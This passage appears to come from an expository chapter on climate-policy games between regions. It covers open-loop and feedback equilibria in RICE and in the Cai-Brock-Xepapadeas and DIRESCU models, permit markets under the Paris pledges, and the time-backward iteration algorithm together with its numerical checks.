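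In the resulting equilibrium, each region eliminates a much smaller share of its emissions than the planner would choose. Warming reaches about 6 °C in 2620, compared with about 3 °C under cooperation. Theory predicts more warming without cooperation, but the size of the gap in 2620 is unreliable. The welfare sum stops at the last period and has no terminal value function, so it leaves out losses from later warming. As a result, emission control falls near the end, both under cooperation and in the equilibrium.

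### A short-sighted kind of feedback

Chen and Shi also let regions react to events, using a method engineers call receding-horizon control. In each period a region observes the state of the world and the actions the others have just taken. It assumes that the others will repeat those actions throughout a planning window of 25, 50 or 100 years, and works out its own best plan for that window. It carries out only the first step of the plan, then plans again in the next period.

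Regions that plan this way cut emissions less in the early periods than in the open-loop equilibrium, and the world becomes slightly warmer. Warming increases as the window gets shorter, because a region that looks only 25 years ahead ignores most of the damage its emissions will do.

The resulting policies depend on the current state, but they do not form a feedback Nash equilibrium. Each region expects the others to keep their policies fixed for decades, although all of them revise their plans each period. Because no region expects the others to react to its emissions, the strategic effect of the two-period game is absent. The extra emissions come from short planning windows and mistaken forecasts, so they do not indicate how far a feedback equilibrium of RICE would be from the open-loop one.

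### Three climate zones and two economies

RICE applies a single global temperature to every region and assumes modest damages. The model of Cai, Brock and Xepapadeas differs on both points. It divides the planet at 30° north and 30° south into three climate zones, the North, the Tropics and the South. Heat and moisture move from the Tropics toward the poles, and high latitudes warm faster than low ones. The South has little economic activity, so the authors merge it with the Tropics into one economy, called the Tropics from here on, and the game has two players.

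Warming affects productivity, the amount that an economy produces from given capital and labour. In the baseline, productivity in economy $i$ and year $t$ is

$$A_{t,i}=\frac{\bar A_{t,i}}{1+\sum_{s=t-10}^{t} d_i^{\,t-s}\big(a_i\Delta_{s,i}+b_i\Delta_{s,i}^2\big)}.$$

- $\bar A_{t,i}$ is what productivity would be if temperatures had stayed at their 2015 level.
- $\Delta_{s,i}$ is the region's warming between 2015 and year $s$.
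- $a_i$ and $b_i$ set how much harm that warming does.
- $d_i$, which lies between 0 and 1, makes the effect of a hot year fade over the following decade.

The need to remember ten years of temperatures in each economy accounts for 20 of the model's 29 state variables.

With the paper's parameters, one year at 1 °C above the 2015 level reduces output in that year by 1.2% in the North and 12.1% in the Tropics. If the warming persists, the effects accumulate, and after a decade the formula gives a productivity loss of about 2.7% in the North and 28% in the Tropics. In DICE, the same global temperature reduces output by 0.8%.

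These parameters are chosen to match projections by Marshall Burke and colleagues (2018), in which warming slows the growth of countries' output. Even on a path that keeps warming near 1.5 °C, tropical output per person in 2099 is 66% of what it would have been without climate change. The baseline reproduces this slower growth through a productivity loss that fades after ten years. In a second version, warming lowers the growth rate of productivity, so the loss is permanent.

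The model has no trade, lending or aid between the two economies. A planner who could move resources freely would send extremely large flows from rich regions to poor ones, which the authors consider unrealistic. Cooperation therefore covers only emissions. The planner adds up the welfare of all people, without Negishi weights to offset differences in income.

### What a tonne costs each region

The table gives the baseline results. The carbon costs are the regional social costs of carbon in 2015, in dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide.

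| | Cooperation | Open-loop equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon cost, North | $806 | $49 |
| Carbon cost, Tropics | $117 | $137 |
| Output per person in 2100, North | $77,484 | $75,091 |
| Output per person in 2100, Tropics | $34,927 | $28,021 |
| Average global warming in 2100 | below 1.5 °C | below 2 °C |

Under cooperation the social cost of carbon is $806 in the North and $117 in the Tropics, although warming barely harms the North. The regional social cost of carbon is a ratio. Its numerator measures the harm that one more tonne does to the whole world, and it is the same for both regions because there is only one value function under cooperation, the planner's. The entire gap therefore comes from the denominator, which measures how much the planner values an extra dollar of capital in each region. That dollar is worth 6.9 times as much in the Tropics, where people are poorer, as in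 the North, so paying for emission cuts in the North reduces welfare much less. Since the planner cannot send money south, it helps the Tropics by making the North cut emissions more.

The $806 figure depends as much on the ban on transfers as on the climate, because the carbon cost would be $259 in both regions if the planner could move resources freely. In the earlier two-region model by Cai and colleagues, the return on capital and the carbon tax are likewise the same in both regions if capital can cross the border without cost.

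It is also well above any tax the North would levy. The North eliminates all its emissions in the first year, and the model's cost parameters imply that a tax of about $360 is enough for that. The authors do not present this as a realistic policy and point out that the model attaches no cost to abrupt changes in emission control. Allowing regions to remove carbon from the air from the start would reduce the two cooperative figures to $486 and $81.

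When the regions stop cooperating, the North counts only its own small losses, and its carbon cost falls from $806 to $49. The tropical cost rises by 17%, from $117 to $137, whereas Kotchen's model would lead us to expect a drop, because a selfish region ignores the damage it does elsewhere.

A selfish Tropics no longer counts harm to the North, but this lowers its carbon cost only slightly because there is little such harm. The North also emits more, which makes the Tropics hotter, and each further tonne then does more damage because damage rises faster than temperature. In 2100 the tropical zone is 1.8 °C above its 1900 temperature instead of 1.3 °C. In the baseline, this extra warming raises the Tropics' carbon cost by more than ignoring harm to the North lowers it.

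The same half-degree accounts for most of the gap in output. Without cooperation, output per person in 2100 is 3.1% lower in the North and 20% lower in the Tropics. The North saves on abatement and bears little of the resulting damage, most of which falls on the Tropics, which have no control over the North's emissions.

The open-loop method may understate the problem. The Tropics price carbon more highly when the North emits more, and this kind of reaction raised emissions in the two-period game. In a feedback equilibrium the North would foresee that reaction and could leave more of the emission cuts to the Tropics. Cai, Brock and Xepapadeas suggest that the open-loop solution may be fairly close to the feedback one. Cai says in his later review that the two are close in some cases and far apart in others.

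### How far the results depend on the damages

Burke and colleagues made several versions of their projections, which differ in how long a hot year continues to affect growth. Cai, Brock and Xepapadeas fitted their model to each of three versions twice, once with productivity losses that fade and once with permanent losses. The table lists the North's figure first and the Tropics' second.

| Projection | Productivity loss | Carbon cost, cooperation | Carbon cost, open-loop | Output lost in 2100 without cooperation |
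|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | fades | $806 / $117 | $49 / $137 | 3.1% / 20% |
| Baseline | permanent | $1,376 / $199 | $47 / $206 | 2.9% / 23% |
| Lower damage in the Tropics | fades | $622 / $91 | $57 / $99 | 2.8% / 9% |
| Lower damage in the Tropics | permanent | $933 / $138 | $101 / $132 | 4.0% / 10% |
| Higher damage in the North | fades | $1,048 / $156 | $268 / $126 | 1.3% / 1.6% |
| Higher damage in the North | permanent | $1,417 / $207 | $319 / $164 | 2.3% / 2.2% |

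The 20% loss in the Tropics is close to the top of the range. It halves under the projection with lower tropical damage, and it almost disappears when the North suffers too. In that projection, warming leaves northern output in 2099 at 77% of its level without climate change. A selfish North then has enough reason to cut its own emissions, and both regions reach zero emissions early whether or not they cooperate. With fading losses, the Tropics reach zero in 2044 with cooperation and in 2049 without it, a delay that makes little difference to the temperature. Cooperation therefore brings the largest gains when one region emits and the other suffers. The evidence on how much the North will suffer is the weakest part of the calibration.

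The rise in the tropical carbon cost without cooperation is also not robust. The cost rises in the first three rows but falls in the other three, where harm to the North is larger and ignoring it has a greater effect.

When losses are permanent, a hot year reduces output in all later years. This raises the carbon cost in every case except that of the selfish North in the baseline projection. Halving the damage parameters cut all four baseline costs roughly in half.

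The authors note that people in the Tropics may adapt, for example by using far more air conditioning, which would reduce the damage. The model leaves out trade, migration and conflict between the regions, through which tropical losses could reach the North.

The finding that selfish regions keep warming below 2 °C this century also needs care, because it depends on assuming that damages are severe, that emissions can be cut instantly, and that there are only two regions, each of which takes into account the harm to billions of people. In Chen and Shi's model, which has twelve regions and much smaller damages, temperatures rise far higher.

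### Pledges with a market for permits

In both of these models, regions are free to choose any emissions. Cai, Malik and Shin instead start from the pledges that governments made under the Paris Agreement and strengthened at Glasgow in 2021. They convert the pledges of 152 countries into yearly emission caps for the 12 RICE regions and assume that every region complies. A region can exceed its cap by buying permits from another region that stays below its own. Global warming in the model is proportional to cumulative carbon emissions, at 2.1 °C per thousand billion tonnes of carbon.

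A one-period version shows how a region decides. Region $i$ has a cap $\bar E_i$ and emits $E_i$. It buys $E^P_i$ permits at the price $m$, or sells them if $E^P_i$ is negative. Its marginal abatement cost, $\mathrm{MAC}_i$, is the cost of eliminating one more tonne. If the region uses every permit it holds, emitting one more tonne has three effects:

- the region saves $\mathrm{MAC}_i$ in abatement;
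- it pays $m$ for another permit, or gives up $m$ by not selling one;
- it suffers the extra damage within its own borders, which is its regional social cost of carbon.

At the best level of emissions the saving equals the two costs, so

$$\mathrm{SCC}_i=\mathrm{MAC}_i-m.$$

The authors find the same relation in their full model for every region that still emits. In 2050 the marginal abatement cost in the United States is \$1,081 per tonne of carbon and the permit price is \$845. The difference of \$236 is the American social cost of carbon, equivalent to about \$64 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Private firms pay for permits but ignore climate damage, so the American government has to add a carbon tax of \$236 to cut their emissions to the level it wants. In this game a region's marginal abatement cost equals the permit price only where its social cost of carbon is zero, whereas earlier studies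 commonly assumed that trading makes the two equal in every region.

When the caps bind, a tonne that the United States does not emit frees a permit, which another region buys and uses, so world emissions stay at the total cap. The result depends on the questionable belief that a tonne cut at home is a tonne less in the air, which each region holds because it takes the others' emissions as given. A region that foresaw the resale would expect no climate benefit from the extra cut and would set its marginal abatement cost equal to the permit price, as the earlier studies assumed. One of the paper's checks supports this. With two other sets of damage estimates, both of which imply a lower social cost for the United States, warming does not change, and the permit price in 2069 is about \$2,290 instead of \$2,059. While the caps bind, the regional taxes change the price and the division of the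 cuts, but not the total.

The algorithm for computing the equilibrium adds a permit market to iterated best response. Each region finds its best path given the others' emissions and a guessed path of permit prices. After each round, the price for a given year rises if the regions together want to buy more permits than they sell, and falls if they want to sell more. The calculation ends after 300 years with a terminal value function, which assumes that people consume 75% of the final year's output in every later year. Extending the horizon to 400 years barely changed the results for the first century.

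Under the pledges the caps are so loose before 2025 that permits are worth nothing. The price then climbs until global emissions reach zero in 2070. Warming reaches 1.7 °C in 2100. The paper's abstract gives a price of \$923 for 2050 where the full text has \$845, so the exact levels should not bear much weight. Moving the date of zero emissions for all regions changes the price much more than the temperature:

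| All regions reach zero emissions in | Permit price in 2049, per tonne of carbon | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | $1,539 | 1.62 °C |
| 2070 | $514 | 1.80 °C |
| 2090 | $335 | 1.98 °C |

The regional social costs differ widely. By 2100 they reach \$682 per tonne of carbon in Africa and \$610 in the group of other Asian countries. Russia's is −\$88, because the baseline damage estimates imply that warming makes Russia more productive. With the two alternative estimates the Russian figure is small but positive.

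When Cai, Malik and Shin hold global emissions constant, trading permits makes every region better off. The gain equals 2.2% of consumption per person in Russia and 0.2% in the United States. With the original caps, however, trading slightly raises emissions, because regions can buy permits that others would have left unused. The authors also find strong incentives to free-ride when only some regions take part.

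All twelve regions in this model commit in 2020 to all their actions for the next three centuries, under caps that never change. Real governments had already revised most of their Paris pledges by 2021. The authors chose this open-loop equilibrium because a version in which regions respond to such changes would need twelve value functions, each depending on twelve capital stocks and the total carbon emitted so far, with kinks wherever a cap starts or stops binding.

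## The time-backward iteration algorithm

With two regions instead of twelve, a feedback solution becomes feasible, though still computationally heavy. DIRESCU, a 2019 model of a northern and a tropical-southern economy, has two value functions, each of which depends on ten continuous state variables and on whether a tipping event has happened. Cai and colleagues solved it with an algorithm they call time backward iteration. It follows the same procedure we used by hand in the two-period game, but over 300 periods and with value functions that have no formula.

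### The steps

1. Choose a last date $T$ and a terminal value function $V_{T,i}$ for each region $i$. In DIRESCU the steps are years and $T$ is 2315, three centuries after the start. The terminal value of a state is the discounted welfare of 300 more years with zero emissions, constant population and technology, and a fixed share of output consumed.
2. For every earlier date, choose a set of approximation nodes $x_{t,1},\dots,x_{t,m}$, the states at which to solve the game. Choose also a family of functions $\hat V(x;b)$, such as polynomials, where $b$ lists the coefficients.
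3. Go to date $T-1$ and take one node. The regions' value functions for the next date are known, so what remains is a stage game. Write down every region's first-order conditions and solve them all together:
$$\nabla_{a_i}\Big\{u_{t,i}(x_{t,j},a)+\beta\,\mathbb E_t\big[\hat V_{t+1,i}\big(f_t(x_{t,j},a,\varepsilon_t)\big)\big]\Big\}=0,\qquad i=1,\dots,n.$$
Here $a$ lists the actions of all regions, and $\nabla_{a_i}$ takes derivatives only with respect to region $i$'s own.
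4. Put the solution $a^*$ back into the braces to get $v_{i,j}$, the value of node $j$ to region $i$.
5. When every node has its values, fit one function per region, by choosing coefficients $b_{t,i}$ that make $\hat V(x_{t,j};b_{t,i})$ as close as possible to $v_{i,j}$ at all the nodes.
6. Move back one date and repeat from step 3, using the functions just fitted, until the first date.

In DIRESCU each region chooses its consumption, its spending on protection against damage and its rate of emission control, so step 3 means solving six equations in six unknowns. The expectation is a simple one, because the only random event is tipping: it is a weighted average of the value if the event happens this year and the value if it doesn't. (DIRESCU puts a more elaborate formula for risk in its place, which changes nothing in the steps.)

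Region 1's conditions take region 2's current actions as given. The value function $\hat V_{t+1,1}$ already includes region 2's later reactions, because it was computed from stage games in which region 2 responded to the state. The computation therefore captures the strategic effect of the two-period game without an explicit term for it.

The terminal value functions are guesses. DIRESCU has a discount factor of 0.985 a year, so a unit of welfare in 2315 counts about 1% as much as one in 2015. Cai and colleagues found that using other terminal functions did not significantly change results for this century. After the backward pass, they run the model forward 10,000 times from the observed state of 2015, drawing the tipping event at random.

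### Fitting a value function through three nodes

The two-period carbon game is a small example of steps 3 to 5. A region that ignored climate damage would emit 1 in the first period, so the stock $S$ at the start of the second lies between 0 and 2. We place nodes at 0, 1 and 2 and solve the stage game at each.

| Stock at the node | Emissions per region | Payoff in period 2 | Final payoff | Value |
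|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.444 | −0.222 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | −0.500 | −0.250 |
| 2 | 0.333 | −0.222 | −0.889 | −1.111 |

We now fit $\hat V(S)=b_0+b_1S+b_2S^2$. The value at $S=0$ gives $b_0=0.222$. The value drops by 0.472 between the first two nodes and by 0.861 between the last two. The difference between these drops, 0.389, equals $-2b_2$, so $b_2=-0.194$, and then $b_1=-0.472+0.194=-0.278$. These match the coefficients of the exact solution, $2/9$, $-5/18$ and $-7/36$. The true value function is quadratic, so three nodes are enough to fit it exactly at every stock, and the first-period emissions of 0.406 are also correct.

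A poorer choice of function gives much less accurate results. If we use only the nodes 0 and 2 and draw a straight line between them, the line matches both values, but its slope is $-0.667$ everywhere. The first-order condition of the first period depends on that slope, so emissions come out at $1-0.667=0.333$, which is 0.073 too low. This error is larger than the whole difference between the open-loop and feedback equilibria in this game, which was 0.043. A feedback solution is only worth computing if the approximation errors are smaller than that difference, so the slopes of the value functions must be accurate as well as their levels.

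### When the equations have no exact solution

In slides from June 2019, step 3 finds actions that satisfy the first-order conditions. The paper that followed in September loosens this. Cai and colleagues explain that solving the equations outright is often difficult, above all where an action sits at a limit or where the node lies near the edge of the region covered by the fitted functions. They therefore let each equation miss by a small amount $\epsilon_i$, the residual, and look for the actions that make the total miss as small as possible:

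$$\min_{a,\epsilon}\;\sum_i\|\epsilon_i\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla_{a_i}\{\cdots\}=\epsilon_i,\qquad a\in D_t(x),\qquad \|\epsilon_i\|\le\bar\epsilon.$$

The braces stand for the same expression as in step 3, $D_t(x)$ is the set of actions that the state permits, and $\bar\epsilon$ is a small cap. If an exact solution exists, the smallest total is zero and the two formulations agree. If none exists, an equation solver fails, but the minimisation can still return a close answer. Without an answer at every node, the algorithm could not complete the fit for that date or any earlier date.

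Near the edge of the domain, some of the actions that a solver tries will move next year's state outside the range in which $\hat V_{t+1,i}$ was fitted, where polynomials become very inaccurate.

In the two-period game, emissions can hit a lower limit of zero if regions cannot take carbon out of the air. At a stock of 5, the derivative of a region's second-period payoff is $1-e_1-(5+e_1+e_2)/4$. This equals $-0.25$ at zero emissions and is more negative at any positive emissions, so no permitted action sets it to zero. Minimising the residuals still gives the right answer, zero emissions, but leaves a residual of 0.25 in each equation, which a strict cap on residuals would reject. The solver should therefore include a complementarity condition, which requires that either the region emits something and the derivative is zero, or it emits nothing and the derivative is zero or negative. Cai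 and colleagues say it is enough to add this condition wherever a constraint binds.

It remains to choose how to measure the total miss. Adding up absolute values, the $L^1$ norm, is typical, but the absolute value of a number has a sharp corner at zero, exactly where the computer is supposed to end up, and standard optimisation programs rely on smooth functions. The remedy is to write every residual as a difference of two non-negative numbers,

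$$\epsilon=\epsilon'-\epsilon'',\qquad \epsilon',\epsilon''\ge 0,$$

and to minimise the sum $\epsilon'+\epsilon''$. At the minimum one of the two is always zero, because otherwise we could lower both by the same amount and keep the difference. The sum then equals the absolute value, and nothing in the problem has a corner. For DIRESCU this adds twelve variables to the six actions. Cai and colleagues also give a cheaper version that keeps only the positive part and so adds six. It can represent a miss in one direction only, which happens to be the direction that occurs when emission control is stuck at its upper limit.

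### Chebyshev polynomials and moving domains

DIRESCU's value functions are combinations of Chebyshev polynomials. These are defined for a variable $z$ between $-1$ and 1 by

$$T_0(z)=1,\qquad T_1(z)=z,\qquad T_{n+1}(z)=2z\,T_n(z)-T_{n-1}(z),$$

so that $T_2=2z^2-1$ and $T_3=4z^3-3z$. Any ordinary polynomial can be rewritten in this form. The advantage is numerical. The plain powers $z^2$ and $z^4$ look much alike over the interval, and a computer has trouble working out how much of each it needs. Chebyshev polynomials oscillate between $-1$ and 1 in clearly different patterns.

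They come with their own nodes. For $m$ nodes the formula is $z_k=-\cos\big((2k-1)\pi/2m\big)$, which for $m=5$ gives 0, ±0.588 and ±0.951. The nodes crowd toward the ends of the interval, where a high-degree polynomial through evenly spaced points tends to swing wildly. At these nodes the coefficients need no equation solving at all:

$$b_0=\frac1m\sum_k v_k,\qquad b_n=\frac2m\sum_k v_k\,T_n(z_k)\quad(n\ge1).$$

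For the carbon game, $z=S-1$ maps the range 0 to 2 onto $-1$ to 1, and the value function becomes $-0.347-0.667\,T_1-0.097\,T_2$. In a larger model, the modeller checks that the last coefficients are tiny, so that adding terms would change little, and raises the degree if they aren't.

The degree a model needs depends on the range of states it must cover, and in a growing economy that range moves. The capital stocks that are plausible in 2020 and in 2200 hardly overlap. Cai describes a method that starts with a narrow domain around today's state and chooses each later domain to contain every state reachable from the previous one under the optimal actions and possible shocks. The optimal actions aren't known until the backward pass is complete, so in practice this takes some guessing and revising. The carbon game has a simple moving domain, a single point in period 1 and the range from 0 to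 2 in period 2.

The alternative is to treat time as another state variable, so that a single function covers all dates. That function must cover every capital stock plausible in any century, so it needs a higher degree and many more nodes. At the last date, the next value of time also falls outside its range, and the restriction that prevents this adds kinks to the value function. Cai reports that with moving domains, polynomials of degree four were enough to accurately solve the versions of DSICE with a tipping event.

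Kinks are harder to deal with in a game than in a planner's problem. In the carbon game with emissions that cannot go below zero, neither region emits anything above a stock of 4, and the value function there is $-S^2/4$. Its slope is $-1.83$ just below 4 and $-2$ just above. The slope jumps because, below 4, the other region responds to an extra unit of carbon by cutting its emissions by a sixth of a unit, while above 4 it has nothing left to cut. A lone planner's value function would have no jump in slope, since adjusting a choice that is already optimal gains nothing to first order. A degree-four Chebyshev polynomial fitted through five nodes on the range from 0 to 8 has a slope of $-1.96$ at the kink, between the two true values.

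### What ten dimensions cost

The usual grid contains every combination of the variables' nodes, so $d$ variables with five nodes each require $5^d$ nodes. Economists call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality.

The number of polynomial coefficients grows far more slowly with the number of variables $d$ if the modeller drops most of the cross terms. A complete polynomial of degree four keeps only the terms whose exponents add up to four or less, so it includes $z_1^2z_2z_3$ but not $z_1^4z_2^4$. It has $\binom{d+4}{4}$ coefficients.

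| State variables | Nodes, five per variable | Coefficients, complete degree four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 | 15 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 126 |
| 10 (DIRESCU) | 9,765,625 | 1,001 |
| 17 (RICE, twelve regions) | 763 billion | 5,985 |
| 29 (Cai, Brock and Xepapadeas) | $1.9\times10^{20}$ | 40,920 |

Cai's slides *Climate Policy in a Dynamic Stochastic Economy* (2019) give the scheme for the feedback game. DIRESCU needs one full grid for the world before tipping and another for the world after it, for a total of $5^{10}\times2$, or 19.5 million, nodes at each date. Each region's value function has 2,002 coefficients at each date. Over 300 years, the algorithm must solve nearly six billion stage games but store only about 1.2 million coefficients for the two regions, so the bottleneck is the number of stage games, not storage. The grid has nearly ten thousand nodes for every coefficient.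 In principle a fit needs only as many nodes as coefficients, but the full grid allows the simple formula for $b_n$.

Within one date, no node depends on any other, so thousands of processors can work on them at once, but the dates must be solved one after another. Cai and colleagues used Blue Waters, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, with one processor acting as master. It assigns nodes to the others, collects the values, fits the functions and sends out the new coefficients for the next date. In *Policy Responses to Climate Change*, a 2018 project report, Cai, Judd and colleagues found that speed rose almost in proportion to the number of machines as they went from 30 to 5,000.

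Exact computing times are available only for an earlier version of the model, which has a planner instead of the game. *Responses to Climate Change in a Dynamic Stochastic Economy* (Cai, 2018) reports that this version had 3.9 million nodes per date and required solving two billion optimisation problems. The job ran for 3.4 hours on about 3,000 processor cores, a total of 1.2 years of processor time, or roughly 0.02 seconds per problem. The 2019 slides repeat these figures, although the grid had by then become five times larger, so they cannot describe the game. The closest figure for the game is in another project report, also titled *Climate Policy in a Dynamic Stochastic Economy* (Cai, Judd and colleagues, 2019), which puts each case studied that year at thousands of machine-hours, compared with about 350 for the planner's run in 2018.

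Each additional continuous variable would multiply the amount of computation by five, so three more would multiply it by 125. Computers have become faster since 2019, but not by enough to make a full grid for RICE's 17 variables practical.

### Other ways to compute a feedback equilibrium

Two older families of methods solve games in discrete time. One is the discretisation method that Ariel Pakes and Paul McGuire (1994) used to study competition between firms, in which actions and states take only a limited number of values. The computer starts with a guess of each player's value and action in every state, then goes through the states repeatedly, updating each player's best action against the others' latest ones, until nothing changes. This handles kinks and all-or-nothing choices easily, but the grid has to be fine because no smooth function fills in the gaps between grid points. If emissions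 in the carbon game could take only multiples of 0.1, the strategic effect of 0.043 would be lost between grid points. But a hundred values for each of ten variables would make $10^{20}$ states.

Projection methods use smooth functions. Rui and Miranda (1996), in *Solving nonlinear dynamic games via orthogonal collocation*, were the first to apply them to nonlinear dynamic games, in a model of international commodity markets. If a game is the same at every date, so is each player's value function, and the same unknown coefficients appear on both sides of the Bellman equation. The modeller looks for coefficients that make the equilibrium conditions hold at all the nodes at once. Miranda and Glauber used the same technique for competitive markets in *Solving Stochastic Models of Competitive Storage and Trade by Chebychev Collocation Methods*. In *A Newton Collocation Method for Solving Dynamic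 Bargaining Games*, collocation took less than half as much computation as iterating on the value functions.

Cai and colleagues do not use projection because the climate game differs from one date to the next. Time backward iteration uses the same polynomials and nodes as projection but solves for one date at a time. This splits the problem into millions of small ones with six unknowns each, whereas projection would require solving for all the coefficients in a single system. Cai classes the algorithm as a mixture of two standard techniques, since it stores value functions, as value function iteration does, but finds the actions from first-order conditions, as time iteration does.

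Certainty-equivalent methods can handle many more variables. They replace future shocks with their averages, solve the resulting deterministic problem from a given state, keep the first action, and repeat this from other states. Cai, Judd and Steinbuks (2017), in *A Nonlinear Certainty Equivalent Approximation Method for Dynamic Stochastic Problems*, solved problems with up to 400 state variables this way with acceptable accuracy. Cai and Judd later simulated future paths directly, without fitted functions, for problems with hundreds of variables on a desktop computer.

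These methods suit planners better than games. For a planner who faces no shocks, computing a path from each state is enough. In a game, such paths give an open-loop equilibrium that the regions recompute every period. In the carbon game, its first-period emissions would be 0.364 instead of 0.406. A certainty-equivalent method is also a poor match for the way DIRESCU's preferences treat risk. Cai doubts that it would be accurate for models with such preferences, but suggests using it to build a terminal value function so that the more exact backward pass can start from an earlier date.

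Neural networks are the obvious candidate for larger games, and Cai and colleagues already allow the fitted function $\hat V$ to be one. Modellers can train a network on states that simulated economies visit instead of on a grid, but they lose the simple formula for the coefficients, and the quality of the fit depends on how well the training went. In November 2025 Cai still listed deep learning among the tools for future work on climate models. Another line of work trains software agents by trial and error inside regional climate models such as RICE-N, which Ecosyste.ms' *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* describes as an open-source version of RICE built to simulate negotiations and agreements. These agents may stop improving without reaching a feedback Nash equilibrium, because there may be better strategies they never tried.

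### Two test games

Cai and colleagues tested their algorithm on two games with known solutions. Both games are stationary, so they used a variant that keeps the same domain and nodes at every date and stops when the value functions barely change from one iteration to the next.

One of them is the commodity-market game of Rui and Miranda. The algorithm gave solutions close to the published ones, although the paper doesn't report how close.

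The other, from Engwerda's (2009) survey *Linear Quadratic Differential Games*, is a linear-quadratic game, meaning one with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. It has three feedback equilibria, and the algorithm converged to one of them. Cai and colleagues conclude that the algorithm can find a feedback equilibrium, "at least one if it exists".

A small game of the same type makes it easier to see what finding one of three involves. Suppose that an imbalance $x$ doubles its own rate of growth as it doubles in size, $\dot x=x+u_1+u_2$, and that two players can each push against it. Player $i$ pays $0.19x^2+u_i^2$ per unit of time, forever. If the players follow linear rules $u_i=-k_ix$, the Bellman equations reduce to

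$$k_1^2-2(1-k_2)k_1=0.19,\qquad k_2^2-2(1-k_1)k_2=0.19.$$

Three pairs of strengths solve these equations and keep the imbalance under control. In one, both players push with strength 0.751. In the other two, one player pushes with strength 1.9 and the other with 0.1, with the roles swapped between the two pairs.

Suppose we solve this game backward from a distant last date. If the two terminal value functions are identical, the players' rules stay identical at every earlier date and approach 0.751. If one player's terminal function is slightly steeper, the gap between the two rules widens by about 65% per unit of time near the symmetric solution, and the computation ends at an asymmetric equilibrium. Over about 75 units of time, a rounding error of one part in $10^{16}$ would be enough to cause this. The computed equilibrium therefore depends on the terminal values and, if the horizon is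 long, on the computer's arithmetic.

Games like this have at most three equilibria in linear rules. Engwerda, in *The solution set of the N-player scalar feedback Nash algebraic Riccati equations*, shows that $N$ players with a single state variable can have at most $2^N-1$ such equilibria. Nortmann, Sassano and Mylvaganam (2024), in *Feedback Nash equilibria for scalar N-player linear quadratic dynamic games*, derive conditions for the number of equilibria when time moves in steps, as it does in a computer. Cavalagli, Bemporad and Zanon, in *Characterization and Computation of Feedback Nash Equilibria*, propose numerical methods that find all of them. Allowing nonlinear rules enlarges the set further. Bressan and Nguyen (2016), in *Stability of Feedback Solutions for Infinite Horizon Noncooperative Differential Games*, find that a linear-quadratic game with one state variable generally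 has either one feedback equilibrium or infinitely many, which fits what Dockner and Van Long found for pollution.

All these results concern games with a single state variable and an infinite horizon. DIRESCU has a final date, so for given terminal values its equilibrium is unique if every stage game has only one solution. Cai and colleagues think the equilibrium might be unique but say they cannot prove it. Their results for this century hardly changed when they used different terminal functions. This is modest evidence for uniqueness, because in the game with three equilibria, changing the terminal function can change the entire solution.

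### False solutions and growing errors

First-order conditions describe a flat spot in a region's payoff, and a flat spot can be the bottom of a valley. The carbon game supplies an example if we add a tipping event at the end of the second period, with a loss of 0.5 and a probability of $1-\exp(-4S_3)$, where $S_3$ is the final stock. Let the second period start from a stock of zero and rule out negative emissions. With equal emissions $e$, the condition for each region is

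$$1-e=\frac e2+2\exp(-8e).$$

It has two solutions, $e=0.109$ and $e=0.660$. The larger one is an equilibrium, in which both regions treat the disaster as nearly certain and emit freely. The smaller one has zero residuals but is not an equilibrium, because it is a local minimum of each region's payoff. If the other region emits 0.109, a region gets a payoff of $-0.194$ by also emitting 0.109, $-0.178$ by emitting nothing, and $-0.107$ by emitting 0.72.

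This stage game has another equilibrium, in which neither region emits, the disaster cannot happen and both get zero, much better than the $-0.273$ each gets at 0.660. The equation above misses this equilibrium because it lies at the limit of the permitted actions, where only a complementarity condition would find it. A solver can return any of the three answers, depending on how the modeller writes the conditions and where the search starts. DIRESCU's tipping probability rises far more slowly than this one, so there is little reason to expect valleys there. But nobody has checked its six billion stage games for valleys, and low residuals would not reveal one.

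Fitting errors can also accumulate, because each date's functions are computed from those of the next date and there are 300 dates. For a planner, if no fit is off by more than $\delta$, the error in the first value function is at most $\delta/(1-\beta)$, or about $67\delta$ with a discount factor of 0.985. The argument doesn't carry over to a game, because an error in region 1's function changes region 1's actions, which change region 2's values. An error can therefore grow as the iteration proceeds, as the tiny asymmetry does in the game with three equilibria.

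Cai recommends two checks on any such solution. The first is to raise the degree and the number of nodes and see whether the results change, which takes a lot of computation in ten dimensions. The second is to shrink the randomness almost to zero and compare the results with a direct solution of the deterministic model. The second check is easy for a planner's problem, but the direct solution of a game is an open-loop equilibrium, which should differ from the feedback one, so the comparison is weak evidence of accuracy.

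### A deviation check

The definition of an equilibrium suggests a better check, which is to see whether a region could gain by deviating. Hold region 2 to its computed rule $\hat\alpha_{t,2}(x)$ and treat that rule as part of the laws of nature. Region 1 then faces an ordinary problem with one decision-maker:

$$W_{t,1}(x)=\max_{a_1}\Big\{u_{t,1}(x,a_1)+\beta\,\mathbb E_t\big[W_{t+1,1}\big(f_t(x,a_1,\hat\alpha_{t,2}(x),\varepsilon_t)\big)\big]\Big\}.$$

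To check the computed rules, we fix region 2's rule and solve region 1's problem backward in time for its best achievable welfare, $W$, searching over region 1's full range of actions and not only stationary points. We then simulate the game with both regions following their computed rules to find the welfare region 1 actually receives. The difference between $W$ and this welfare is what region 1 could gain by abandoning its rule. We repeat the check with the roles swapped. If neither region can gain more than a trivial amount from any state, the rules are very nearly an equilibrium, whatever method produced them.

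In the example with the valley, the check would detect the false solution, since a region gains 0.087 by jumping from 0.109 to 0.72. It is less sensitive to moderate errors. With the straight-line fit, both regions emitted 0.333 in the first period instead of the correct 0.406, an error of 18%. Yet each region's best deviation, which is to emit 0.427, gains it only 0.006, less than 3% of its payoff, because a payoff is nearly flat around its maximum. Computing carbon taxes to within a few per cent therefore requires deviation gains much smaller than this. The check also cannot show that an equilibrium is unique, as every equilibrium passes it.

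One can also search for an equilibrium by repeating the re-optimisation until neither rule changes. Strategy function–value function iteration, which Cai has since used for games over a shared lake, is based on this idea.

Cai and colleagues don't report a deviation check for DIRESCU. A full check would require solving two more problems on the same scale as the planner's. A partial check would need very little computation. It could take a few thousand states from the 10,000 simulated futures, hold one region's actions fixed in each, and search over all permitted values of the other region's three choices for that year alone. Because this check still relies on the fitted functions for the following year, it would find stage-game solutions where a region could do better by choosing differently, but not errors in the fits.

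## A North and Tropic-South model with a tipping risk: DIRESCU

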